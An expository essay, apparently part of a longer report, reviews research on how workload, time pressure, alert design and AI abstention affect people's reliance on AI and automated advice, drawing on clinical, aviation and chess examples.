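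*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) examined who starts the interaction in a study of 17 US Army aviators. In five-minute trials, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and answered communications all at once. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt also suggested it if their performance on a task dropped too far.

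Aviators who followed a prompt rated their workload at 20.8 on average, against 15.9 for those who didn't. The experimenters didn't control these ratings, so the association may not be causal. An aviator who was struggling for some other reason might have reported a high workload and also welcomed the help. The experimenters did vary the order of easy and hard stretches within a trial, and this made no difference to how much the aviators used automation. But the two orders differed little in average difficulty (6 and 7.2 on the simulation's scale), so this was a weak test of whether workload affects reliance.

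The aviators switched on automation unprompted in 59 of 68 trials for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only about 25 of 68 for each of the other two tasks. Resource management and tracking need continuous attention, so automating them frees the most attention. Aviators who used more automation scored higher but reported no less workload, perhaps because they kept watching what the automation was doing.

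### A clock on each decision

Time limits are easier to impose than a realistic mix of tasks, and experiments on AI advice have used them more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumor cells. They judged 20 images alone, then the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

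The researchers measured reliance by how far each expert moved toward the AI's estimate. If an expert first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the expert then says 32%, the expert has moved 12 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the advice gets a weight of 0.6. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. An earlier paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports 0.49 and 0.55 from what appear to be the same data, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

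Some of the rise may not be reliance, because this measure ignores whether people move toward the AI's estimate or away from it. Suppose an expert ignores the AI but, on seeing the image again after two weeks, says 25% instead of 20%. The measure gives the advice a weight of 0.25. If the expert instead moves away from the AI's estimate, to 15%, the weight is still 0.17. A countdown that only makes estimates more scattered will therefore raise the measured weight, and the experts' unaided estimates did get worse under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression in which the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but noisier first estimates can shift weight to the AI there too, because the AI and the expert both estimate the same true percentage.

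They also counted harmful switches, in which an expert was first on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing and then moved to the wrong side with the AI. There were 19 in 280 judgments (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. In these cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but the errors varied so widely that chance could easily produce such a gap between two groups of 19. The experiment is better evidence that time pressure moves experts slightly toward advice than that it makes them accept more serious mistakes.

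*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect among online workers. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying written rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Over-reliance meant giving the AI's answer when it wasn't the best.

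In a first experiment, 159 people worked both with and without timers on the screen. When the advice appeared together with the puzzle, over-reliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference. However, people who had worked under time pressure stayed fast after the timers disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In a second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without them. With timers, the recommended maximum was 60 seconds per puzzle, but people could take longer. The figures below show the change from no timers to timers. Choosing the best medicine scored 1, and choosing the second-best scored 0.5.

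| When the advice appeared | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After the person's own answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix of the above | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

When people received the advice with the puzzle, time pressure raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points but lowered the average score by only 0.03. Without advice, it lowered the average score by 0.15. The advice raised scores by 0.11 when people had plenty of time and by 0.23 when they were in a hurry, so people in a hurry had more reason to use it, even though they accepted more bad recommendations.

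Some of the over-reliance was also fairly harmless. Half of the AI's imperfect recommendations were valid medicines that people could easily confirm would work. Someone who confirms this and moves on counts as over-relying, but that may be sensible when other patients are waiting. The equivalent in an emergency department would be accepting an adequate antibiotic when a slightly better one exists, which is far less dangerous than giving a blood thinner to someone with an ulcer.

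Time pressure does not always increase reliance. It did not in the experiments that Shaw and Nave (2026) report in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, although they expected it to. They ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, using questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is tempting but wrong. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others.

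In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. People who had it got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% right when it wasn't. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with very little scrutiny.

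In the second experiment, 228 of 485 people had a 30-second limit for each question. With the chatbot available, they answered 39% of questions correctly, compared with 52% for people with no limit. But they consulted it slightly less often (on 50% of questions, compared with 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% of the time, compared with 75%). They followed its correct answers less often (67% of the time, compared with 80%). That may partly be because people who ran out of time couldn't follow the chatbot, and Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer.

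People under the time limit were worse at replacing a wrong answer with a right one. In an analysis of all three experiments, people under time pressure corrected 6% of the wrong answers they consulted, about 12 percentage points less than without it. They rejected 14% in favor of another wrong answer, an increase of about 8 points. So a busy person may still suspect that the advice is wrong but have no time to work out what is right. Researchers who measure only how often people reject bad advice will miss this drop in successful corrections.

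The third experiment shows that the habit can change. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers more often than the other participants did (42% versus 20%) and followed its correct answers slightly more often (92% versus 88%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which one helped. Even with both, they followed most of the wrong answers they consulted.

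Time pressure may have had different effects because people got the advice in different ways. In the tumor and alien experiments, the advice was already on the screen, but Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat, which took up some of their 30 seconds. It may also matter whether people have already settled on an answer. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise. Giving them less time to revise usually lowered their reliance, presumably because keeping an answer takes no time.

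### Many decisions in a row

Earlier decisions in an emergency department shift may affect later ones. *When Do Decision-Makers Rely on AI?* (2024) proposes that, over a series of decisions, people rely on AI more as their total workload grows and less as they repeatedly disagree with it. To test this theory, the researchers had 53 young business professionals in a laboratory and 88 managers at one firm select innovations with AI support. They also interviewed 20 people.

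If both forces are real, they will be hard to separate in practice, because more decisions also bring more disagreements. A physician who disagrees with her advisor in 10% of cases would disagree twice in 20 cases and six times in 60. If people react to the share of cases in which they disagree, a longer shift should change reliance little, but if they react to the number, reliance could decline over the shift even as the workload pushes it up.

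A decline of this kind could do harm, because advice changes a decision only when it differs from what the person would have done anyway. If the physician discounts the advisor after six disagreements in which it was right, she relies on it too little in exactly the cases where it could have helped. She can avoid this only by finding out who was right, which in medicine often takes days.

A heavy workload may also affect how people learn from the advisor's record. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), subtitled "evidence for selective pathway effects", examines whether load disrupts some of the ways people update their trust from one trial to the next while leaving others intact. A busy physician might, for example, still notice when the advisor was helpful but miss its mistakes. Her trust would then rise through the evening however good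 or bad the advice was.

People can also keep habits from a busy period after it ends, as they did in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment. If the same is true of physicians, those who learn to accept flags quickly during a rush may continue to do so on a quiet night, when they could easily check them. But the experiment lasted only four five-minute shifts, so it didn't test whether the habit lasts until the next day.

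### Who relies more

In the alien experiments, people's tendency to over-rely on the AI was fairly stable. Those in the more over-reliant half during the first 10 minutes tended to be in that half during the last 10, with or without time pressure. People who over-relied less early on generally did better in the second half of the session than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the over-reliers did not beat both. On hard puzzles under time pressure, over-reliers who saw the advice with the puzzle averaged 55%, and those who had to answer first averaged 70%.

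Swaroop and colleagues couldn't reliably predict who would over-rely on the AI. They asked people about personality, enjoyment of effortful thinking and performance under time pressure, but none of the answers significantly predicted over-reliance. Observing a person's early behavior seems more useful, preferably under time pressure. In the first experiment, over-reliance in the opening shift predicted over-reliance in the other three shifts only if the opening shift had timers. The groups were small, but this suggests that watching people work without time pressure may reveal little about how they will behave when busy.

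According to the magazine overview, people with more working memory tend to benefit more from automation, but this finding doesn't show whether they also catch more errors. Shaw and Nave used a two-minute test to measure a related ability, fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In their first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher had about a quarter of the odds of following the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second, fluid intelligence made no clear difference to whether people followed the chatbot, with or without the time limit.

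Across all three experiments, people with higher scores depended somewhat less on whether the chatbot was right. They may have had more attention to spare, but the questions were reasoning puzzles, so they were presumably also better at solving them unaided and had a better answer to compare with the chatbot's. To separate attention from skill, an experimenter would need a task that people with more and less working memory do equally well when it is their only task.

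Trust in AI was a more consistent predictor. People who reported more trust consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answers more often, and the time limit didn't noticeably change this. By contrast, in Ranes and colleagues' study of 17 aviators, trust questionnaires didn't predict how much participants used the automation, though such a small sample could easily have missed a real relationship.

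The more experienced pathology experts relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues sorted the experts into four bands, from under 5 years' experience to over 15, and the weight given to the AI's advice fell by about 0.06 with each band. This implies a difference of about 0.18 between the least and most experienced, three times the effect of the countdown, but only two of the 28 experts had under five years' experience. Experts can also be wrong to discount advice. Those who were more confident in their final answers relied on the AI more, perhaps because seeing the AI's number match theirs made them surer.

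### When load makes people ignore advice

Reading advice and reconciling it with one's own view takes effort, and a busy person may decide not to bother. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) calls this effort cognitive burden and cites earlier research in which people took less advice from AI as the burden rose. The paper proposes that for people who see themselves as experts, the burden comes partly from repeatedly judging whether to trust the advice. This would help explain why the people best able to catch an advisor's errors may also be among the first to stop reading its advice.

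Poor advice can slow people down. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had 36 students sort shapes into two categories within two seconds, sometimes with suggestions from an automated aid. Students responded significantly more slowly when the suggestions were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, than when they had none, although they could have ignored them. An aid that was right 82% of the time didn't make them significantly faster than working alone. The researchers left out four students who did worse than chance on difficult shapes when the more reliable aid was wrong, and these may well have been the students who over-relied on it most.

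Doing several tasks at once can make the problem worse. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, about 50 people worked in a multitasking simulation, some of them with a table that logged recent changes in the situation. People with the table reported a higher mental load, 7.2 against 6.3 for those without it. The table had been more useful in studies where people had only one task, and the researchers suggest that people with several couldn't spare the attention to make sense of it. This differs from the failure in the 1993 flight simulation, where people watched too little.

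Evidence on difficulty is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues review studies in which people relied more on automation when tasks were hard, and one in which merely labeling a task as difficult had this effect. But when difficult tasks also carried higher rewards, people tended to trust their own abilities instead. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which people used less AI-generated text as writing tasks called for more complex thinking. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study that found more dependence on automation under time pressure and another that found less.

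High stakes may also reduce reliance. According to the review *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, people are less likely to accept AI recommendations for high-stakes decisions, partly because they are accountable for the result. Most experiments on load used puzzles or simulations in which a mistake harmed nobody. A physician who might have to explain a death may therefore move toward the advice less than an online worker treating fictional alien patients in an experiment. For the physician, ignoring the advice may be a greater risk than following it too readily.

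### What decides the direction

Much of this disagreement makes sense if a heavy workload simply makes time more valuable. Following the flag and deciding alone each take some minutes, and each leads to some errors. The physician does better to follow the advice when

value of a minute × (minutes to decide alone − minutes to use the advice) > (chance the advice is wrong − chance she is wrong alone) × loss from an error

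Suppose a professional needs 6 minutes to decide a case alone and 1 minute to read and follow an AI advisor's flag. The advisor is wrong 15% of the time, she is wrong 5% of the time, and each error loses 60 minutes. Following the flag saves 5 minutes, but the advisor's extra errors lose an average of 6, so on a quiet night she should decide for herself. On a busy evening, when each minute spent deciding counts double, the time saved counts as 10 minutes and the average loss from errors is still 6, so she should follow the flag.

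Now suppose the advisor is more accurate than she is, wrong 5% of the time to her 15%, but its report takes 5 minutes to read, while she can decide alone in 1. Reading the report takes 4 extra minutes and avoids an average loss equivalent to 6 minutes, so she should read it on a quiet night. On the busy evening those 4 minutes count as 8, so she should ignore it. The same increase in workload makes her follow the less accurate advisor and ignore the more accurate one.

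Load can also make a decision-maker more likely to be wrong alone, as it did the people who treated aliens without advice, and that makes advice more worth following. So some of the extra reliance in these experiments may have been reasonable, though nobody has shown that participants noticed they were doing worse and relied on the advice more for that reason.

The time needed to use the advice is one of several conditions that could decide which way load pushes people.

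| Condition | Load should raise reliance most when | Load should raise it less, or lower it, when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Using the advice is quicker than deciding alone | Using the advice is slower | Inferred |
| Task priority | The supported task has low priority | The supported task has high priority | Tested once, by Alami and colleagues |
| Order | The advice comes with the case | The person answers first | Tested by Swaroop and colleagues |
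| Who starts | The advisor presents or prompts | The person must ask | Inferred |
| Doing nothing | The advice takes effect | The advice lapses | Inferred |

The entry on time is an inference because none of these experiments varied both workload and the time needed to use the advice. The aviators followed prompts more when they felt busier, while Shaw and Nave's participants didn't open the chat more often under a time limit. This difference may depend on whether the advice appears unprompted or people have to request it, but the experiments also differed in many other ways, including the task and the people. Only an experiment that offers the same advice both ways could show whether that was the reason.

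The result for priority may also depend on what happens when a person does nothing. A busy physician has little time for a low-priority task, so she will tend to leave the system's default in place. Suppose the advisor adds a follow-up appointment to the schedule and it stays there unless she removes it. If she never looks, she has in effect followed the advice. If the appointment instead expires at midnight unless she approves it, she has in effect ignored the advice. A designer could therefore turn over-reliance into under-reliance by changing only the default, even if the advice, its accuracy, her workload and the amount she reads all stay the same.

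## Choosing when the advisor should speak

An AI advisor can comment on every case, only when the physician asks, only when it detects a risk, or at a natural break in the physician's work. Designers should make this choice first, because physicians can't benefit from advice they don't read, and reading it takes time from something else.

An advisor that comments on every case can help with any of them, but it also uses the most attention. If a note takes 15 seconds to read, notes on 1,000 cases take more than four hours, and in most of those cases the physician would have made the same decision without the note. An advisor that waits until she asks avoids interrupting her, but it helps only with problems she already suspects. She might well ask about the breathless patient in bay 5, but she is less likely to ask about the patient in bay 3, whose clot she hasn't noticed.

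The usual compromise is to flag only the risky cases. How well this works depends heavily on how many false alarms come with the real ones.

### Alarms when most cases are fine

Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are real problems, and a designer can choose between two alarms. The sensitive one catches more of the problems, and the selective one raises fewer false alarms.

| | Sensitive alarm | Selective alarm |
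|---|---|---|
| Share of real problems flagged | 90% | 70% |
| Share of other cases flagged | 10% | 2% |
| True alerts | 18 | 14 |
| False alerts | 98 | about 20 |
| Total alerts | 116 | about 34 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 16% | 42% |
| Problems found by examining 30 alerts at random | about 5 | 12 or 13 |

Because the 10% false-alarm rate applies to the 980 cases with nothing wrong, false alerts far outnumber true ones. If the physician has time to examine only 30 alerts, she finds more than twice as many problems with the less sensitive alarm. The more sensitive alarm is better only if she can examine more than about 90 of its 116 alerts.

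If each alert has a score, she can start with the highest-scoring ones instead of picking at random. The two alarms may be the same model with different alert thresholds. In that case, the 34 highest-scoring alerts on the sensitive alarm's list are the ones the selective alarm would have raised, and she can continue past them if she has time. This works for a list she reads when she chooses. When alerts interrupt her one at a time, she can't compare them with later ones, so the threshold matters much more.

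The selective alarm misses six of the 20 problems, and the harm this does depends on what she does when the alarm is silent. Suppose she would find half of the problems, or 10, without any alarm. With the selective alarm, she finds 12 or 13 among the alerts, plus about three of the six it missed, provided she examines unflagged patients as carefully as before. If she assumes unflagged patients have no problem, she misses those three, which cancels more than half of the alarm's benefit.

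### Why clinicians dismiss most alerts

Hospitals have used simpler alarms for decades, mostly to warn about drug interactions and allergies, and clinicians dismiss most of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review that found override rates between 49% and 96%. These rates don't seem to have fallen much. According to *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, studies of hospital prescribing repeatedly find that clinicians override more than 90% of allergy alerts.

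A high override rate is weak evidence of alert fatigue (a declining response to alerts after many false or unimportant ones), although fatigue is the usual explanation. A physician who read every alert from the sensitive alarm and dismissed only the false ones would override 84% of all its alerts. According to the same review, prescribers considered most of their overrides of allergy alerts appropriate, though they were judging their own decisions.

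Researchers have rarely measured alert fatigue directly. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a way to tell whether alert fatigue was present. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from baseline, which would distinguish physicians who have stopped reading alerts from those who read them and disagree. Nobody has validated this measure yet.

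Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue against each other. Clinicians may get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones (overload), or they may respond less and less to an alert as they get used to it (desensitization). Over three and a half years, the 112 primary care clinicians in the study, who worked in and around New York City, together received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders, and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts led anyone to change an order.

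The evidence favored overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders were such repeats. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later copies 88% of the time.

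If the 30% drop is a causal effect, adding reminders soon stops increasing the number that clinicians accept. Going from one reminder per visit to three, about the number these clinicians received, would raise the number accepted by a little under half. At six per visit, clinicians would accept no more than at one and would have five more to dismiss. These figures are only a rough guide because Ancker and colleagues did not vary the number of reminders experimentally, and the clinicians they compared also differed in other ways.

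The number of patients clinicians saw in a year did not affect whether they accepted alerts. This doesn't contradict the experiments on workload, because a yearly total is a poor measure of how busy a clinician was when a particular alert appeared, and the records didn't cover interruptions or time pressure.

Evidence on desensitization is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders over time, and only one showed an early peak and then a decline. That reminder was for flu shots, and later in the season more patients had probably had theirs elsewhere. But Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

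A narrow alert can hold people's attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) describes an alert that appears when a clinician orders certain painkillers for a patient whose genes slow the drug's breakdown. Clinicians accepted it in 1,479 of 2,361 cases (63%), and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and about 96% for other patients. Many of the overrides may therefore have been deliberate decisions by clinicians who thought the patient had already tolerated the drug.

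Marking some alerts as more urgent also appears to help. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a hospital sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. It is hard to tell how much of this difference came from the marking, because the levels covered different problems and a mandatory alert is presumably hard to get past even for a doctor who disagrees with it. Reminders made up 42% of all alerts but accounted for only about 1% of the prescriptions stopped, so the hospital could have dropped them with little loss.

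Having a model select the alerts can reduce their number much further. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes a commercial machine-learning system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Compared with the hospital's older rule-based system, it raised close to 100 times fewer alerts, which were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure could be a rate per alert or a total, and comparing alert systems requires both. If it is a rate, the total number of changes fell by about 90%, and whether that was an improvement depends on how many of the lost changes mattered. If it is a total, the new system was better on all three measures.

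### Interrupting or waiting for a break

The reminders that Ancker and colleagues studied usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record, which wasn't necessarily when she could act on them. An advisor could instead hold a flag until she signs the prescription she is writing. That would spare her the risk of resuming at the wrong step after an interruption, but it would delay help for the patient in bay 5.

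Suppose she will finish the prescription in 3 minutes. Interrupting her adds a 2% chance that she skips a step, and a skipped step loses 200 minutes on average, so interrupting loses an average of 4 minutes. The flag has a 42% chance of being right, as with the selective alarm. If each minute of delay in treating a real clot does harm equivalent to losing 2 minutes, waiting loses an average of 3 × 0.42 × 2 = 2.52 minutes, and the advisor should wait. If the patient is getting worse quickly and each minute of delay does five times as much harm, waiting loses an average of 12.6 minutes, and the advisor should interrupt.

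The numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests that an advisor should hold each flag until the next break unless delay is dangerous. To do this, the advisor must be able to tell when a break is coming, for instance because the physician signs an order or closes a chart.

### Staying silent on purpose

Professionals can also tire of an advisor that gives opinions rather than alarms. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital using AI tools to diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and estimate bone age. In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgments without explanation, which made the radiologists less certain.

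Only the lung cancer specialists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgments. They had developed ways to question a result and relate it to what they saw themselves, which took a lot of time when they were already overextended. Radiologists in the other two departments either regularly ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much reflection. Since the departments differed in their tools, diseases and staff, the study can't show that the extra effort was why the lung cancer specialists used the results.

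An advisor can reduce this demand by abstaining, which means deliberately staying silent on some cases. It can abstain when it is unsure, and also when it is confident but the person doesn't need help. Suppose a physician makes mistakes in 10% of cases of one type. Advice would correct 60% of those mistakes but mislead her in 2% of all cases, for a net reduction in errors of 4% of cases. If each error loses 60 minutes, the advice saves an average of 2.4 minutes per case, so it is worth reading if that takes one minute. In another type of case, she is wrong only 3% of the time. The same advice would then correct her in 1.8% of cases and mislead her in 2%, so it would do slight harm even if reading it took no time.

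An advisor's silence may also affect how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (October 2026), giving 455 online participants eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two good options and several clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

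For one group, the AI gave advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice only when it judged this to be beneficial. On two decisions, picked at random from the third to the sixth, this group's screen showed only "No advice available." At the same stage, the group with constant advice received two recommendations for the second good option, which were correct but of little use to anyone who had already chosen well. For the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the person hadn't chosen, in both groups, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

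They also compared the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, whom they called experts, with everyone else.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted by self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Advice accepted by everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden reported by self-rated experts (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden reported by everyone else (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

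When the AI was sometimes silent, the experts accepted more advice and the other participants tended to accept less, though the drop could be due to chance. The two groups' reactions differed statistically significantly. Because experts made up a quarter of the participants, the two changes almost exactly cancel out on average, so silence would appear to have no effect if only the average were reported.

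The advice was always correct and the silences were random, so better advice can't explain the result. Skill doesn't explain it either, because people's opinion of their own skill predicted how they reacted to silence, while their accuracy before seeing advice did not.

The advisor's silence seems to have kept experts from losing interest in its advice, but did not clearly make them more interested than at the start. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at cases where an expert's first choice was wrong. Before any silence, experts accepted advice at similar rates, 61% in the group that would later experience silence and 57% in the other. Afterward, the rates were 67% in the group with silences and 41% in the other, though this comparison rests on only 182 answers. Experts in the group with silences also ended up with the right answer more often, relative to everyone else, but this finding was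 exploratory.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the pattern to the cognitive burden of weighing advice. Experts avoid some of this burden each time the advisor stays silent, but people who don't consider themselves experts still have to solve the problem, now without help. The burden ratings fit this explanation, but burden seems to account for only a small part of the pattern. The researchers estimate that lower burden raised experts' acceptance by about 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15. Also, people rated the burden at the end, so those who had accepted more advice may simply have remembered the task as easier.

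It is also unclear whether the experts valued the silence or disliked the advice the other group got instead. Being told to swap one good option for another could make people stop listening. The researchers checked this and found that experts who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, but the group was small. The distinction may not matter much to a designer, since an advisor should hold back pointless recommendations anyway.

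A more serious limit is that the AI was never wrong. If silence makes experts more receptive to all advice, they will also accept more bad advice, and this experiment couldn't detect that. It also lasted about 15 minutes and tested people who considered themselves good with money, not physicians with patients waiting. It is still reasonable to try selective advice with experienced staff and steadier guidance with novices, as long as the designer measures the two groups separately.

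The screen should also show why the advisor is silent. "No advice" could mean that the advisor assessed the patient in bay 3 and found no problem, that its assessment was uncertain, or that it lacked the data to make one. The physician can relax a little in the first case, but in the other two she needs to check the patient herself.

### Whether the model knows when it doesn't know

An advisor can stay silent when it is unsure only if it can recognize that it is unsure, and AI models differ widely in this ability. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and allows them to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly.

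In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike some models, GPT-6 Astra guessed less without losing accuracy.

Two hypothetical models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first has a hallucination rate of 51% and gives about 20 wrong answers, while the second has a rate of 5%, gives about two, and declines the rest. A physician can take the second model's answers fairly seriously, but about a quarter of the first model's answers are wrong, and she can't tell from the screen which ones.

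A low rate isn't enough to recommend a model, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In September, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. A designer needs to know both how much a model knows and how often it guesses.

Even a model that does well on this test may be bad at estimating whether its advice about a patient is right. The test covers general facts, and knowledge about blood thinners doesn't reveal an ulcer that is missing from the chart. A designer should therefore measure how often the advisor is wrong when it speaks, using cases like those it will be used on, including some with missing records.

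### "Look here" or "do this"

When an advisor speaks up, it can mark a decision as important and leave the person to choose what to do (an attention signal), or it can recommend what to do (an action signal). Poulidis and colleagues compared the two in a 2025 chess experiment, which they describe in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*.

About 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with official master titles, played full games of chess. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged the moment as critical. In the rest, they had no help. Chess suits this question because programs play it far better than people, so the advice was almost always good and the researchers could measure the quality of every move.

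Players did better with either kind of signal than with no help. Action signals improved the flagged move more, but on the moves that followed, players made more mistakes, took longer and had trouble regaining their rhythm. Poulidis and colleagues call this the "uncharted waters" effect. Attention signals improved the flagged move less, but they made players slow down and think, and the following moves improved too.

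The worse moves have at least two possible causes. A player who follows a recommendation may reach a position she hadn't planned for and doesn't understand. She may also stop thinking so hard, as one participant admitted: "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." More explanation might help with the first problem but probably not the second.

The first problem casts doubt on whether an advisor should always recommend the best action. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best move for a strong chess program is best only if strong moves follow it. A person who can't find those moves may do better with a simpler one. Suppose a drip for the patient in bay 5 is worth 10 if the physician repeats the blood tests and adjusts the dose on time, but only 2 if she doesn't. A simple injection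 is worth 8 either way. If she manages the follow-up 60% of the time, the drip is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average, so the advisor should recommend the injection, even though the drip would be better if she always followed up.

How much an attention signal helps also depends on the user's expertise. For expert players, attention signals delivered more than 70% of the benefit of action signals, while weaker players gained less from them and often needed to be shown the move. Similarly, a senior physician who reads "look at bay 5 again" will probably know what to look for, but a first-year trainee may look and not notice anything.

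Attention signals also take more time to handle than action signals. If the physician spends 5 minutes working out what to do about each of the selective alarm's 34 alerts, she will need almost three hours. Reading and following a recommendation for every alert might take 34 minutes in total, but she would then treat about 20 patients who have nothing wrong with them. Poulidis and colleagues suggest using action signals when speed matters more than reflection, such as when a pilot is about to collide with another aircraft, provided the signal is reliable. Their experiment can't show how reliable it has to be, because their tool's advice was so accurate.

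For bay 5, a flag that says "possible clot, check bleeding risk before treating" may be a good compromise. It prompts the physician to check the chart, where she can find the ulcer, and it takes less time than starting from nothing. Nobody in the chess experiment received a mixed signal like this, so a designer would have to test it. The test should cover the decisions that follow the flag as well as the flagged one, because the chess experiment would have found action signals better in every way if it had stopped at the flagged move.

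### Questioning how someone is deciding

A conversational advisor must also choose whether to discuss how a person is making a decision before answering their narrow question about it. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note by a research organization, argues that when the decision is important enough, an AI system should point out how much is at stake and ask whether the person is going about it in the right way. They may be deciding too quickly, alone, with too little information, or between two options when there are more.

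In one of the note's examples, a senior executive at an AI company is about to meet several teams that all want more computing power, and asks an AI advisor how to divide it. In the note's ideal response, the advisor first asks whether such an important decision should depend on who argues best in a meeting. The executive answers that there is no time for a longer process. The advisor accepts this, recommends a division, and suggests telling the teams that the process needs another look later. Current AI systems mostly went straight into detailed analysis when given the same question.

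The calculations of how much checking a physician has time for treated her hour as fixed. But a question about the process may lead her to realize that the decision can wait until morning or that a colleague could take it over. When she has 20 flags and time for 13 checks, a colleague's help may be more useful than better advice on any one flag.

The note also warns repeatedly that people may find such questions annoying or preachy, especially if they come often. It proposes keeping them mostly for high-stakes decisions. If someone has asked a clear question and given enough context, the advisor should answer it. The advisor should hold back if it expects the person to be frustrated, and consider whether they would thank it for the interruption, even if only in hindsight.

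Stakes are a better guide than frustration to when the advisor should ask someone whether they are rushing. The people most annoyed by the question may be the ones in the greatest hurry, and some of them will be making a mistake. Suppose the question takes a minute to answer and changes the decision in one case out of 100. It is then worth asking only if each change saves more than 100 minutes on average. That rules out the question for a follow-up appointment and allows it for a decision where a mistake would lose 6,000 minutes, unless a minute's delay is itself dangerous.

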